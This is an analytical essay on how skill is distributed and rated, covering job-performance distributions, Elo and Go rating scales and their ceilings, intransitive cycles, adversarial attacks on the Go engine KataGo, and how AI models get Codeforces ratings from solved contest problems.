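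Beck, Beatty and Sackett (2014) replied in *On the Distribution of Job Performance* that extreme tails are "in many cases an artifact of measurement". They set out seven conditions a measure has to meet before anyone can use it to infer the distribution of performance. It has to reflect behaviour, combine many behaviours, include the full range of performers and the full range of performance, cover a fixed period, compare similar jobs, and be free of distortion by people's motives. Using data from workplaces, laboratories, athletics and computer simulations, they showed that measures which broke one or more conditions produced skewed curves, while measures closer to meeting them fitted a bell curve better.

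Counts of articles in the five leading journals do badly against that list. They leave out every researcher who published nothing there, reflect editors' decisions as well as authors' work, and compare the head of a large laboratory with a student who helped with one paper. But a defender of O'Boyle and Aguinis could answer that universities and firms reward articles, sales and awards, and that these are unequal however the underlying behaviour is distributed. Much of the dispute is about whether "performance" means how well people work or how much results from it.

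Managers' ratings don't settle whether job performance follows a bell curve. O'Boyle and Aguinis excluded them because organisations often train or instruct raters to spread their scores along one. *Evaluating Indicators of Job Performance*, a doctoral dissertation by Chambers (2016), found that managers' ratings fit a bell curve and objective measures fit an exponential one. That is consistent with O'Boyle and Aguinis's explanation, but Beck and his co-authors could equally take it to mean that managers see the behaviour and the objective counts distort it.

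Aguinis himself later revised the claim about power laws. Joo, Aguinis and Bradley (2017), in *Not All Nonnormal Distributions Are Created Equal*, compared seven curves on 229 samples of about 625,000 people, including bank tellers and grocery checkers as well as writers and athletes. They concluded that an exponential tail was probably the dominant shape in 75 percent of the samples. (They include in this group power laws that an exponential decline cuts off at the top.)

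Output at the top differs greatly between a pure power law and a distribution with an exponential tail. In one illustration of a pure power law with a very heavy tail and 1,000 people, the top 10 percent produce 99.5 percent of all output, and the leader produces more than seven times as much as the runner-up. With an exponential tail, stars are still far more common than under a bell curve, but the leader is rarely far ahead of everyone else.

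Joo and his co-authors link each distribution shape to a way that differences in output build up. Exponential tails arise when some people produce output at a faster steady rate than others. Lognormal curves arise when past success raises a person's rate, so that leads compound. Pure power laws come from rare, unpredictable jumps, and bell curves come from pressures that make people's output more alike. An exponential tail in output could therefore come from modest differences in skill that last a whole career.

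Multiplication can also turn modest differences in skill into large differences in output. *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, points out that if many skills matter for research and their effects multiply, output follows a lognormal curve. Someone who is 1.5 times as good as a typical colleague at each of five such skills would produce 7.6 times as much without being extraordinary at any one of them.

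### What one step at the top is worth

Forecasters of AI progress need to estimate how much better the best researchers are than average ones, so they can predict how much faster research would go if machines matched the best instead of the average. *AI Futures Model* (2025) is from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts when AI will reach major milestones. It assumes that "research taste", meaning skill at setting research directions, choosing experiments and learning from them, follows a lognormal curve among human researchers. The median researcher is assigned a value of 1, and a researcher at the 99.9th percentile, 3.1 standard deviations higher, is assigned 3.7.

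Each standard deviation therefore multiplies the value of a researcher's judgement by about 1.53. The table combines this factor with the rarity calculation for a bell curve with a standard deviation of 300 points.

| Rarity | Rating points from the level above | Research judgement (median = 1) | Gain from the level above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | | 1.7 | |
| Top 1% | 313 | 2.7 | 1.0 |
| Top 0.1% | 229 | 3.7 | 1.0 |
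| Top 0.01% | 189 | 4.8 | 1.1 |
| Top 0.001% | 164 | 6.1 | 1.3 |
| Top 0.0001% | 147 | 7.5 | 1.4 |

The rating steps shrink by more than half toward the top of the ladder, while the gains in judgement grow in absolute terms. In percentage terms, each gain is smaller than the last, falling from 56 percent to 23 percent. Whether the final steps are short or long again depends on the scale, and an employer who pays for output has good reason to care about steps that look tiny on a rating list.

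AI Futures Project describes some of the model's parameters as intuitive guesses. In 2026, one of the forecasters raised his median estimate of the multiplier from 3.7 to 4, and another chose 4.35, after seeing early results from a new test of research taste.

Only a survey with twelve answers directly tests whether each standard deviation of skill multiplies a researcher's value by the same factor. If it does, the factor per standard deviation should be the same from the 90th percentile to the top as from the median to the top. The median ratio of the two factors was 1.01 if the top researcher is the best of 1,000 and 0.95 if the best of 100, both close to the expected 1. But the respondents gave opinions about their colleagues' value, which nobody measured, and converting percentiles into standard deviations assumes a bell curve. The forecasters themselves advise treating the result with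 great caution.

Critics object that the model averages the judgement of all researchers in a company, so three people in a thousand who each count as 3.7 supply about 1 percent of the total. In a real laboratory those three may set the direction for everyone else's work, which would give them far more influence. The forecasters accept this and have said they meant to change the averaging but didn't get to it.

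Extending the curve beyond people is harder to defend. In the model, a "superintelligent AI researcher" is one whose lead over the best human researcher in a company is twice the best human's lead over the median. That puts it about nine standard deviations above the median. At a constant factor of 3.7 for every three standard deviations, it would have about 51 times the median researcher's judgement (3.7 × 3.7 × 3.7). No human data exist near that level, and one critic said he had no idea whether such a researcher would find ideas fifty times better. The model includes limits that slow growth at the far end, so the constant factor is an approximation for the human range.

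Research taste may not be a single quantity that a person carries from one problem to the next. Another critic argues that it comes from experience with experiments in a particular field and loses value as the field moves into new territory. If so, a researcher three standard deviations above the median today might be only two above it after a change of method. A forecast of automation also doesn't need to treat research taste as a separate skill. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), from the AI evaluation organisation METR, leaves it out, and its median forecast is still that AI will do more than 99 percent of AI research and development by late 2032.

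Pay is a poor measure of the gap between good and great researchers. According to Epoch AI, star researchers at leading AI companies may earn over a hundred times as much as an average postdoctoral researcher in the field. Epoch AI explains this with the economist Sherwin Rosen's "superstar effect", in which small differences in ability produce huge differences in pay when one person's work reaches a very large market and extra workers can't replace quality. Suppose a company can run ten large experiments at a time, and a star learns something from three of them while a very good researcher learns something from two. Hiring more very good researchers mostly yields the same two insights, so the company will pay a great deal for the third, even though the star is only one and a half times as productive.

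Studies of working experts have the opposite problem. Kell and Wai (2019), in *Right-Tail Range Restriction*, warn that a narrow range of ability among experts can hide its effect. The apparent lack of correlation between IQ and productivity among scientists may therefore not show, as some writers on expertise argue, that ability stops mattering above a certain level. If ability is normally distributed, its standard deviation among the top 1 percent is only about 31 percent of that in the whole population. A correlation of 0.5 between ability and output in the population then falls to about 0.18 within the top 1 percent, even though each extra point of ability adds just as much output. A study of fifty scientists from that group would probably find no significant relationship.

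## Where rating scales stop measuring evenly

Chess ratings crowd together near the top of the list, partly because of the scale rather than the players. Very different records can produce the same expected score, so large differences on one measure of strength show up as small differences on another. In chess, this compression grows as players improve, so it matters most for machines at or above the level of the best humans.

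### Draws

If every game has a winner, a player with a 100-point Elo lead wins about 64 games in 100 and loses 36. If 60 of the games are draws, the same player wins 34 and loses 6. Each draw counts as half a win, so the Elo formula treats the two records as equal, even though the weaker player wins six times as many games in the first.

| | No draws | 60% draws |
|---|---|---|
| Wins, draws and losses in 100 games | 64, 0, 36 | 34, 60, 6 |
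| Wins for each loss | 1.8 | 5.7 |
| Chance of winning a ten-game match | 73% | 90% |
| Chance of tying it | 16% | 7% |
| Chance of losing it | 11% | 3% |

The Bradley-Terry model has no place for draws, and statisticians have added one in two main ways. Rao and Kupper (1967), in *Ties in Paired-Comparison Experiments*, required a player to win by a margin, which they represented by a number θ of at least 1:

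P(i wins) = u_i / (u_i + θ u_j)

The chance that *j* wins has the same form, and whatever probability remains goes to a draw. Davidson (1970), in *On Extending the Bradley-Terry Model to Accommodate Ties in Paired Comparison Experiments*, gave draws their own term, which is largest when the players are equal:

P(i wins) = u_i / (u_i + u_j + ν√(u_i u_j))

P(draw) = ν√(u_i u_j) / (u_i + u_j + ν√(u_i u_j))

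Under Davidson's model, the ratio of the two players' strengths is the ratio of wins to losses. A record of 34 wins, 60 draws and 6 losses therefore gives a ratio of 5.7, which is a lead of 301 points, with ν at 4.2. Rao and Kupper's model gives a lead of 181 points for the same record, with θ at 5.5, and Elo gives 100. The leads differ because the models handle draws differently. The Elo figure is the right one for predicting points in a tournament, while Davidson's is more useful for predicting who will win a game that isn't drawn.

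Davidson's model can also be used to calculate how much draws shrink the Elo scale. For small gaps, the Elo gap equals the gap in Davidson strength multiplied by the share of games between equal players that are not drawn. At ν = 4.2, equal players draw 68 percent of their games, so a 100-point gap in Davidson strength becomes a 32-point Elo gap. If equal players drew 90 percent of their games, the Elo gap would be about 10 points.

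Draws become more common as players get stronger. Labelle (2021), in *Elo Win Probability Calculator*, estimates the draw rate by assuming that being awarded the win in every drawn game is worth 0.6 of a pawn. A pawn is worth more Elo points among strong players because they know how to exploit it. His formula gives a draw rate of about 14 percent between two players rated 1200, 31 percent at 2000 and 62 percent at 2800. It extrapolates to 94 percent at 3600, roughly the rating of the best chess programs. If that's about right, draws would hide nearly all of an improvement at that level.

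One advantage of draws is that they make the estimated Elo gap more precise, because results vary less. If a player scores 64 percent over a hundred games, the standard error of the gap is 36 points with no draws and 21 points if 60 percent of the games are drawn.

### The rating of perfect play

Chess programs play so close to perfectly that people argue about where their ratings will stop. In *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?*, Friedel (2026) argues that nothing will ever be rated much above 4000. He reasons that if chess is a draw when neither side makes a mistake, as is widely believed, then a program that calculates deeply enough can always at least draw, and no amount of computing power will let another program beat it. He estimates that programs will reach this point at around 4000 but doesn't derive the number. One of his readers extrapolated the rising share of draws in computer games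 around 2010 and got 3800, but now thinks 3700 may be closer.

If chess is a draw, ratings probably have a ceiling of some kind, and its height depends on how often the best existing engine would draw against a perfect opponent. The engine would never win, so its expected score would be half the fraction of games it drew.

| Games the engine draws (it loses the rest) | Engine's expected score | Perfect player's lead in Elo points |
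|---|---|---|
| 24% | 12% | 346 |
| 50% | 25% | 191 |
| 80% | 40% | 70 |
| 90% | 45% | 35 |
| 98% | 49% | 7 |

In his seminar notes *CSE702 Fall 2025 Week 3 Monday* (2025), Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo who analyses chess games statistically, calls a strategy "top-class" if it scores at least 25 percent against every possible opponent. He thinks it plausible that the best engines already qualify, given slow games and a little randomness in their choice of moves. If so, no player can be rated more than about 200 points above Stockfish 17, a leading engine, and the limit on ratings is no higher than the 3800s. Regan treats 3500 to 4000 as the reasonable range for that limit.

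If Stockfish is rated about 3650, Friedel's figure of 4000 for a perfect player implies that the perfect player would beat it in about three games out of four. No perfect player exists to test this. Engines draw with each other very often, which suggests that they rarely make losing mistakes, but two engines with the same blind spot would also draw often.

Regan also estimated the rating ceiling from human games. He measured how often players at each rating choose the move an engine prefers, and how much their moves lose on average in the engine's evaluation. Both measures change roughly in a straight line with rating, so he extended the lines to full agreement and zero loss. The first line reaches full agreement above 5000, though major engines choose the same move as each other only about 75 percent of the time. The second reaches zero loss at 3193 for games from the second half of 2024,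 which can't be the ceiling because existing engines are rated hundreds of points higher. The engine used for the analysis ran at a strength of about 3100 to 3200, and Regan warns that estimates above 3100 from these data need other supporting evidence.

Perfect play also doesn't determine a single rating. A player that never makes a losing move but chooses at random among the moves that keep the draw would often drift into passive positions and make it easy for strong opponents to draw. If it drew every game against engines rated 3650, its rating from those games would be 3650. If it won half its games against grandmasters rated 2800 and drew the rest, it would be rated 2991. Another perfect player that set traps could be rated far higher against both groups.

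Organisers of engine tournaments often start games from openings that favour one side, which produces more wins and spreads the ratings out again. The size of the rating gaps then depends partly on which openings they choose.

### Ranks and stones in Go

The board game Go has almost no draws, because White usually receives compensation that includes a half point. Players have long measured strength in handicap stones, the extra stones that the weaker player places on the board before the game starts. Amateur ranks, each worth about one stone, run from about 30 kyu for beginners up to 1 kyu, then from 1 dan to 7 dan for strong players. Professionals have a separate series of dan ranks.

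The European Go Federation sets every amateur rank at 100 rating points, with 1 dan at 2100. These are not Elo points. According to the European Go Database's *The official database of Go tournaments in Europe*, the current algorithm took effect on 4 April 2021. A software library, Docs.rs' *skillratings 0.29.0*, implements it, and its rule for the odds that player A beats player B simplifies to

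odds = ((3300 − R_B) / (3300 − R_A))^7

The odds depend on how far each player is from 3300. They are (2200/2100)^7, or 1.4 to 1, between players at 1100 and 1200, and (600/500)^7, or 3.6 to 1, between players at 2700 and 2800. The table compares this with the European Go Database's description of the formula in use before 2021.

| Weaker player's rank | Rating | Expected score of a player one rank higher, current formula | Same, old formula | One rank in Elo points, current formula |
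|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 kyu | 100 | 56% | 62% | 39 |
| 10 kyu | 1100 | 58% | 66% | 57 |
| 1 dan | 2100 | 65% | 73% | 106 |
| 4 dan | 2400 | 70% | 76% | 143 |
| 7 dan | 2700 | 78% | 81% | 222 |

One Go rank is worth nearly six times as many Elo points at 7 dan as at 20 kyu. Stronger players make fewer large mistakes, so a small advantage at the start is more likely to last until the end.

Dave de Vos, who did the federation's statistical work, fitted the pattern to about a million tournament games from 1996 to 2019. In the forum thread *ELO width of Tygem ranks*, he reports that the stronger player won 57 percent of games one rank apart at 13 kyu, 64 percent at 1 dan and 76 percent at 7 dan. The current formula gives 57, 65 and 78 percent for the same ranks. It fits less well around 4 kyu, where it gives 61 percent and he reports 58.

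A player in another thread, *New EGF algorithm implemented*, objected that wrongly rated players would distort such a fit. Suppose the weaker player wins 20 percent of games at some rating gap, but in a fifth of those games the two players are really equal. The weaker player then wins only 12.5 percent of the other games. Errors in both directions make favourites look weaker, so they don't cancel out. The same player later simulated ordinary rating fluctuations and found that they barely affected the fit. Players whose ratings are badly wrong remain a problem at wide gaps, where a few of them can account for most of the upsets.

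#### A stone between professionals

Labelle estimates that a stone is worth about 302 Elo points for professionals. He starts from statistics showing that one extra point of compensation changes the share of games won by 3.1 percentage points, converts that to Elo, and multiplies by 14, the number of board points he assumes a stone is worth. He calls this "bold extrapolation", but the result agrees reasonably well with the federation's formula, which gives the same value at a rating of about 2900, or a professional of 7 or 8 dan on its scale. Estimates for weaker players are much lower, and an online server whose typical player is around 4 kyu uses about 50.

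Go's nine professional ranks are spaced only 30 rating points apart, so the full range is 240 points, or 2.4 stones. A 9-dan professional should still beat a 1-dan professional in about 97 percent of even games. Among players around 10 kyu, a player with the same 240-point advantage should win about 69 percent.

AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's top-ranked player in May 2017, shows how far Elo ratings and handicap stones can diverge. Grace (2020) notes in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* that a version from that October won 89 of 100 games against the May version, a lead of 363 Elo points. If the May version was at least as strong as a world champion, at about 3000 on the European scale, the October version was less than one stone better.

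The 3300 in the formula acts as a ceiling. In the forum thread *EGF Rating System Commission Report 2020*, de Vos takes it to correspond roughly to perfect play, three or four stones above a world champion, and he puts the best programs about one stone below it. The champion's distance from perfect play is fairly small in stones but unlimited in Elo points, because under this formula a player at exactly 3300 would win every game. In chess, draws keep the distance finite. De Vos's interpretation is an extrapolation, because the formula comes from games between people, nearly all of them rated far below 3000.

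### Changed rules and separate pools

A scale with even spacing can still drift over time. Players usually join a rating list while they're still improving, and they take points from established players as they rise. If the system doesn't add points to compensate, ratings slowly fall for the same standard of play. The European Go Federation's *Rating System Commission* (2020) estimated that someone who was 2 dan in 2000 would have been 1 dan by 2020 without getting any weaker. The 2021 update recalculated past ratings and raised a typical player just below 1 dan from 1992 to 2068.

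In chess, FIDE made a larger correction in March 2024. It raised every rating below 2000 by 40 percent of its distance from 2000, so a player at 1000 gained 400 points and one at 1900 gained 40. *FIDE adds rating points to more than 300 000 players* (2024), a Chess.com report, gives about 350,000 players whose ratings were due to change and close to 70,000 higher-rated players whose ratings were not. The correction also compressed the lower part of the scale. A player rated 1900 had an expected score of 91 percent against one rated 1500. After the correction, the same two players were rated 1940 and 1700, and the expected score fell to 80 percent. An AI program rated 1500 on the old list would have to be placed at about 1700 on the new one, even though its play had not improved.

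FIDE has also changed how it treats lopsided games several times. Under its 400-point rule, a rating gap wider than 400 points counts as 400, so the favourite's expected score can't exceed 92 percent and a win earns at least 0.8 points. Chess.com's *FIDE Faces Backlash After Rule Changes, Accused Of 'Stealing' Rating Points* reports that from 2022 until February 2024, a player could benefit from the rule only once per tournament. FIDE then removed that restriction, but since October 2025 the rule has not applied to players rated 2650 or above. FIDE's *Change in Rapid & Blitz Rating Regulations* (2024) states that, since December 2024, a rapid or blitz game across a gap of 600 points or more doesn't count if either player is rated above 2600.

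In Friedel's *Why FIDE dropped the 400 point rule* (2025), Jeff Sonas, a statistician who advises FIDE, explains the October 2025 change. He looked at 199 games from 2022 and 2023 in which players rated 2600 to 2799 met opponents rated below 2000. The favourites scored 192 points, or 96.5 percent. They gained rating points because their expected score under the 400-point rule was only 92 percent. Without the rule, the expected score in FIDE's table is close to 100 percent, so the same results would now lower their ratings. The American grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura lost 3.4 rating points when he scored 5.5 out of 6 in a Canadian tournament soon after the change, according to *Keymer Storms To No. 4, Gukesh Back in Top 10* (2025). Sonas suggests that a 500-point or 600-point cap would have matched actual results better.

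The logistic curve fits these games better than the bell curve, but it also underestimates how often the favourites slip. At a gap of 700 points, the logistic formula predicts that the favourites would drop about 3.5 points in 199 games, and the bell curve predicts about 1.4. They dropped 7, which the logistic formula would predict for a gap of only about 575 points. Some of the weaker players were probably improving juniors whose ratings hadn't caught up, which is the distortion that the Go critic described. Whatever the cause, very wide rating gaps between people overstate the difference in results, and chaining such gaps together to rate a machine carries the error along.

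Chess engines get their ratings almost entirely from games against other engines. A rating of 3600 on an engine list and Carlsen's 2804 on FIDE's list look 800 points apart, but few recent games connect the two pools, and FIDE's corrections don't carry over to the engine lists. An engine's rating also depends on its hardware and time limits, which vary between tests. Regan notes that one list allows 15 minutes for every 40 moves on a particular processor, while a leading engine championship gives each side 30 minutes plus three seconds a move. The best engines are certainly far above Carlsen, but the 800-point gap is much less certain than a gap between two players on the same list.

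### Cycles

None of these problems challenges the assumption that a single number can describe a player. That assumption fails when results run in a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki et al., 2020) examines where such cycles occur and proves that Go contains cycles at least 2^1000 strategies long, so a cycle-free account of the whole game is impossible. Czarnecki and colleagues also generated many artificial players for small games, including Connect Four and Go on tiny boards, and counted the cycles among players of similar strength.

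Cycles were rare among the weakest players, most common in the middle and rare again near the top. A plot of the games with strength as height and the amount of cycling as width looks like a spinning top. The intuitive explanation is that there are few ways to lose to everybody and few ways to play so well that nobody can exploit you, but many ways to be mediocre, each with its own weaknesses. In *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021) found a similar shape in more than a billion online games between people.

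Ratings do not necessarily become more trustworthy as machines pass the best humans. The top of Czarnecki's figure is perfect play, and a machine can beat every person while still playing well below that level. In Go, this gap affected how far ratings could be trusted.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go engines. Their first successful program exploited a technicality in the scoring rules, and some Go players dismissed it. A later one won on the board by luring KataGo into building a ring-shaped group of stones and then surrounding the ring, a threat KataGo did not detect until it was too late. It won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo at strengths well above human level, although amateurs could beat it easily. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers,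 learned the method and won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program without a computer's help.

A score of 97 percent corresponds to a lead of about 600 Elo points. If KataGo and the attacking program were the only players in the pool, the attacker would be rated about 600 points above one of the strongest players in the world. If the pool also included a few hundred amateurs, the attacker would fall below most of them, and no single rating would predict both its wins against KataGo and its losses to amateurs.

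KataGo's developers responded by adding positions with ring-shaped groups to its training. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng et al., 2024) tested that defence and two others: repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different type of neural network. Some of the defences stopped known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with variations on the same ring. A rating list of ordinary engines and people would not have revealed the weakness, because hardly any of them play that way.

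## Rating an AI by the contest problems it solves

Chess and Go programs get their ratings by playing opponents. An AI that writes code can get a rating without entering a contest, because contest problems have ratings too.

In competitive programming, people have a few hours to write short programs that solve mathematical puzzles. A judging system runs each submission against tests and accepts it only if it passes them all. Codeforces, the leading site for these contests, rates contestants on a scale like that of chess. A rating of 1600 puts a contestant in the top 11 percent of active users, and 2400 in the top 1 percent, according to *Assessing the Impact of Retrieval-Augmented Generation on Algorithmic Problem-Solving* (2026).

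Codeforces also gives each problem a difficulty between 800 and 3500, which is the rating at which a contestant has a 50 percent chance of solving it during the contest. For a contestant rated *r* and a problem of difficulty *d*, the chance is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((d − r)/400))

This is the Rasch model in Elo points, with the problem as the opponent.

### From solved problems to a rating

Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *LiveCodeBench Pro*, treat a language model as a virtual contestant. For each problem *i*, they record *y* as 1 if the judge accepts the model's program and 0 if not. The model's rating is the value of *r* that maximises

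L(r) = Σ [y_i ln P_i + (1 − y_i) ln(1 − P_i)] − (r − μ)² / (2σ²)

The sum measures how probable the results are at a given rating. The last term is the prior, a bell curve centred on μ with standard deviation σ. The paper does not state the values of μ and σ.

Suppose an AI attempts five problems and solves three. Without the prior, its rating is the one at which its predicted chances of solving each of the five problems add up to three, about 2400.

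| Difficulty | Chance of solving it at a rating of 2400 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1400 | 99.7% | solved |
| 1800 | 96.9% | solved |
| 2200 | 76.0% | failed |
| 2600 | 24.0% | solved |
| 3000 | 3.1% | failed |

A rating estimated from only five problems is very imprecise, with a standard error of about 266 points. A prior centred on 1500 with a standard deviation of 400 would lower the estimate to about 2130. If the AI had instead solved 60 of 100 problems spread over the same five difficulties, the same prior would lower it only to about 2380.

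The AI would have received the same rating whichever three problems it had solved. Zheng, Cheng and colleagues say their method gives a higher rating to a model that solves harder problems, even if its pass rate is no better. This is true when two models attempt different problems, but if they attempt the same problems and solve the same number, the formula gives them equal ratings.

### LiveCodeBench Pro in 2025

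The benchmark had 584 problems from before 25 April 2025, taken from Codeforces and from university and school competitions. The researchers collected problems as contests released them, before solutions could appear online. Each model had one attempt per problem and no tools. Problems rated up to 2000 counted as easy, those above 2000 but no higher than 3000 as medium, and the rest as hard.

| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard | Rating | Place among contestants |
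|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini-high | 83.1% | 53.5% | 0% | 2116 | top 1.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.4% | 25.4% | 0% | 1992 | top 2.3% |
| o3-mini | 77.5% | 16.9% | 0% | 1777 | top 4.9% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 56.3% | 9.9% | 0% | 1442 | top 18.0% |
| GPT-4o | 9.9% | 0% | 0% | 592 | top 83.1% |

Zheng, Cheng and colleagues concluded that a large gap remained between these models and human grandmasters, citing the zeros in the hard column. But the formula gives a contestant rated 2116 a 0.6 percent chance of solving a problem rated 3000, so a score of roughly zero on such problems is expected at that rating.

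The other two columns are more surprising. If difficulties are spread evenly within each tier, a person rated 2116 should solve about 94 percent of the easy problems and 19 percent of the medium ones. OpenAI's o4-mini-high solved fewer easy problems than such a person would, but nearly three times as many medium ones. Even if every medium problem lay between 2000 and 2400, the formula would predict only 39 percent. The model's success rate falls with difficulty much more slowly than a person's, so its rating averages a weaker performance on easy problems with a stronger one on medium problems.

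OpenAI had reported a rating of 2719 for o4-mini, about 600 points higher than LiveCodeBench Pro's figure for o4-mini-high. The two evaluations used different conditions.

### How attempts change a rating

A model that can submit several programs for a problem needs only one of them to pass. In LiveCodeBench Pro, the rating of o4-mini at its medium setting rose from 1793 with one attempt to 2334 with ten.

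OpenAI (2025), in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*, gave its o3 model a rating of 2724, in the top 0.2 percent of contestants. It simulated twelve contests from December 2023 to August 2024, estimated o3's finishing place in each, and chose the rating that made those places most likely given the other contestants' known ratings. For each problem, OpenAI generated 1,162 answers with o3, ranked them with a learned scoring function, and allowed ten submissions.

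OpenAI also published how many of the 1,162 answers to each problem were correct, which makes it possible to separate the effects. The last column below shows the rating at which the difficulty formula predicts the same number of solved problems.

| Answers submitted for each problem | Problems solved, of 102 | Implied rating |
|---|---|---|
| One chosen at random | 46 | about 2110 |
| Ten chosen at random | 62 | about 2525 |
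| Ten chosen by ranking | 73 | about 2830 |

The model's rating changes by about 700 points depending on how submissions are chosen from the same set of answers. On one problem rated 2300, only 6 of the 1,162 answers were correct, so ten random submissions would have had a 5 percent chance of including a correct one. The ranking put a correct answer first. Human contestants also try several ideas and discard most of them before submitting, so ranking isn't clearly unfair. But the first row is the relevant one for a reader who wants to know what a single request to the model would produce.

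The estimate of 2830 differs from OpenAI's 2724 because the two methods use different evidence, and the difference is within the error. The 102 problems give a standard error of about 70 points, the same as 25 games against an equal opponent, because most of the problems were too easy or too hard to be informative. The model solved all 35 problems rated 1800 or lower and only 3 of the 24 rated 3000 or higher.

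### Tools and speed

A model with a terminal can compile its program, run the examples in the problem statement, and check a fast solution against a slow one that is easy to get right. Without a terminal, o4-mini-high made unusually many compilation errors in LiveCodeBench Pro. Zheng, Cheng and colleagues suspect that it had learned to rely on a compiler to catch them.

They attribute the roughly 400 points between 2334 and OpenAI's 2719 to tools, but call this a conjecture. The two ratings also come from different problems and rating methods. OpenAI has more direct evidence from its experiment with o1-ioi, a version of an earlier model that it trained further on programming. Discarding answers that failed the public tests raised the rating from 1807 to 2092, and a fuller selection method raised it to 2214.

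Speed matters because Codeforces awards fewer points for a problem as the contest goes on. In December 2024, before OpenAI had explained its method, the Codeforces user raoxj calculated what a performance rating of 2727 would require from a model whose correct solutions each took less than a minute. In three recent contests open only to top-division players, the model would need to solve problems rated 1600 to 1700 every time and have a 70 to 80 percent chance of solving those rated 2100 to 2400. According to raoxj, someone rated 2200 or 2300 has that level of problem-solving skill. A commenter added that an average master-level contestant would probably also reach 2700 if given a week to do a three-hour contest.

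The objection applied less to o3 than raoxj feared. OpenAI gave the model the median score of the people who solved the same problem after the same number of failed attempts, and reported that using its real speed would have raised the rating. The median is still generous on hard problems, because only strong and fast contestants solve them. LiveCodeBench Pro ignores time, and Zheng, Cheng and colleagues estimate that assuming unlimited typing speed gives an advantage of 200 to 300 points.

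### Which problems, and whose difficulty

To keep out problems that o3 might have seen in training, OpenAI used only contests held after o3's training data ended and searched that data for similar problems. LiveCodeBench Pro instead collected problems on the day they appeared.

Ratings were unstable even on fresh problems. On successive recent contests, o4-mini-high fell from above 2300 to around 1900, and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost nearly 600 points. Zheng, Cheng and colleagues suggest that contest organisers were choosing problems that language models fail to solve, to limit cheating, and that the style of contests may have changed. Cheating could also shift the rating scale, because if enough contestants secretly use AI, problems that are easy for AI will get lower difficulty ratings, and solving them will raise a model's rating less.

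The difficulties also depend on who took part. Codeforces runs separate contests for different levels, from Division 4 for beginners to Division 1 for experts. *Setting problem difficulties* (2020), a post on the site, describes a Division 3 problem with a difficulty of 2600. By definition, people rated 2600 should solve it about half the time, but people with that rating who joined unofficially solved the whole contest in about an hour. If easier divisions overstate difficulty, models should get higher ratings there. In LiveCodeBench Pro, ten models had an average rating of 1422 on Division 4 contests and 1111 on contests that combined Divisions 1 and 2. The researchers explain the gap by saying that harder contests need more original ideas, and both explanations may be true.

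At the top of the scale, a problem's difficulty can depend on a few contestants. Remosk, another Codeforces user, points to a problem with a difficulty of only 2700 even though just three contestants solved it. Remosk guesses that one of the three had a rating of about 2000, far below his real strength.

The same thing may explain two of o3's strangest failures. It never solved two problems, rated 1900 and 2000. Each was the last problem of its contest and came right after one rated 3500, so their ratings are probably too low. A third failure looks real. Only 1 of o3's 1,162 answers was correct on a problem rated 2000, in the middle of the difficulty range, while 690 were correct on a problem rated 2900 in another contest.

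### An uneven profile under one number

Language models' performance varies more across problem types than people's does. Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, whose team included medallists from international programming contests, labelled every problem by hand and calculated separate ratings for each type.

Raw pass rates were misleading here too. The model o4-mini-high solved 75 percent of two-pointers problems, which use a simple technique for scanning a list, but only 37 percent of segment-tree problems, which use a more elaborate way of storing data. The segment-tree problems were much harder, with an average difficulty rating of 2629, against 1777 for two pointers. After adjusting for difficulty, the model's rating was 2495 on segment trees and 1923 on two pointers.

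The model performed above grandmaster level (2400) on segment trees, combinatorics and dynamic programming, a method that builds a solution from smaller subproblems. These types require knowledge or long, orderly derivation. On interactive problems, where the program has to exchange messages with the judge, its rating fell to around 1500. Most models were below 1500 on game theory and on other types where the solution depends on noticing one unexpected fact. The gains from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, also varied by problem type. DeepSeek R1 was rated nearly 1,400 points above its non-reasoning counterpart on combinatorics, but barely above it on game theory.

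The experts also compared 125 failed submissions from o3-mini with 125 from people of similar rating. The model made 34 more errors in the logic of the algorithm and 25 fewer in turning the algorithm into code. It also failed the examples given in the problem 45 more times, a mistake that people can usually avoid by running their program first. So a model and a person with the same rating may solve the same number of problems in a contest but will tend to fail on different ones.

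Problems with the same difficulty number vary in a similar way. greateric, a Codeforces user, distinguishes "standard" problems, which nearly everyone above a certain rating solves, from "hit or miss" ones, where strong contestants often fail and weaker ones sometimes succeed. The formula gives every problem the same curve. A model allowed many attempts will gain most on problems where guessing helps. With ten attempts, o4-mini improved most on types that included game theory and others that contestants can often solve by trying out a plausible rule.

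### The ratings in 2026

The 2025 results are out of date. Codesota's *LiveCodeBench Pro*, a copy of the leaderboard last checked in May 2026, lists Gemini 3.1 Pro at 2887, Gemini 3 Pro at 2439 and GPT-5 at 2176. A model rated 2887 should solve about a third of problems rated 3000, on which every model in the original study scored zero. The copy's lower ratings need some care, because it puts o3 at 1010, below DeepSeek R1, which is hard to reconcile with any of the results above.

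Google's February 2026 announcement, *Gemini 3 Deep Think*, reports a higher Codeforces rating of 3455 for Deep Think. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* (2026), the rating comes from one attempt at each of 222 problems above a difficulty of 1500, from contests between April and October 2025. A contestant rated 3455 has a 93 percent chance of solving a problem rated 3000 and a 44 percent chance at 3500, the top of Codeforces' difficulty scale. Codesota puts the strongest people near 3800, above the hardest problem, so there is another ceiling effect. The result shows that Deep Think is far beyond the models of 2025, but few problems are hard enough to measure its distance from the best people, and their difficulty ratings are the least reliable.

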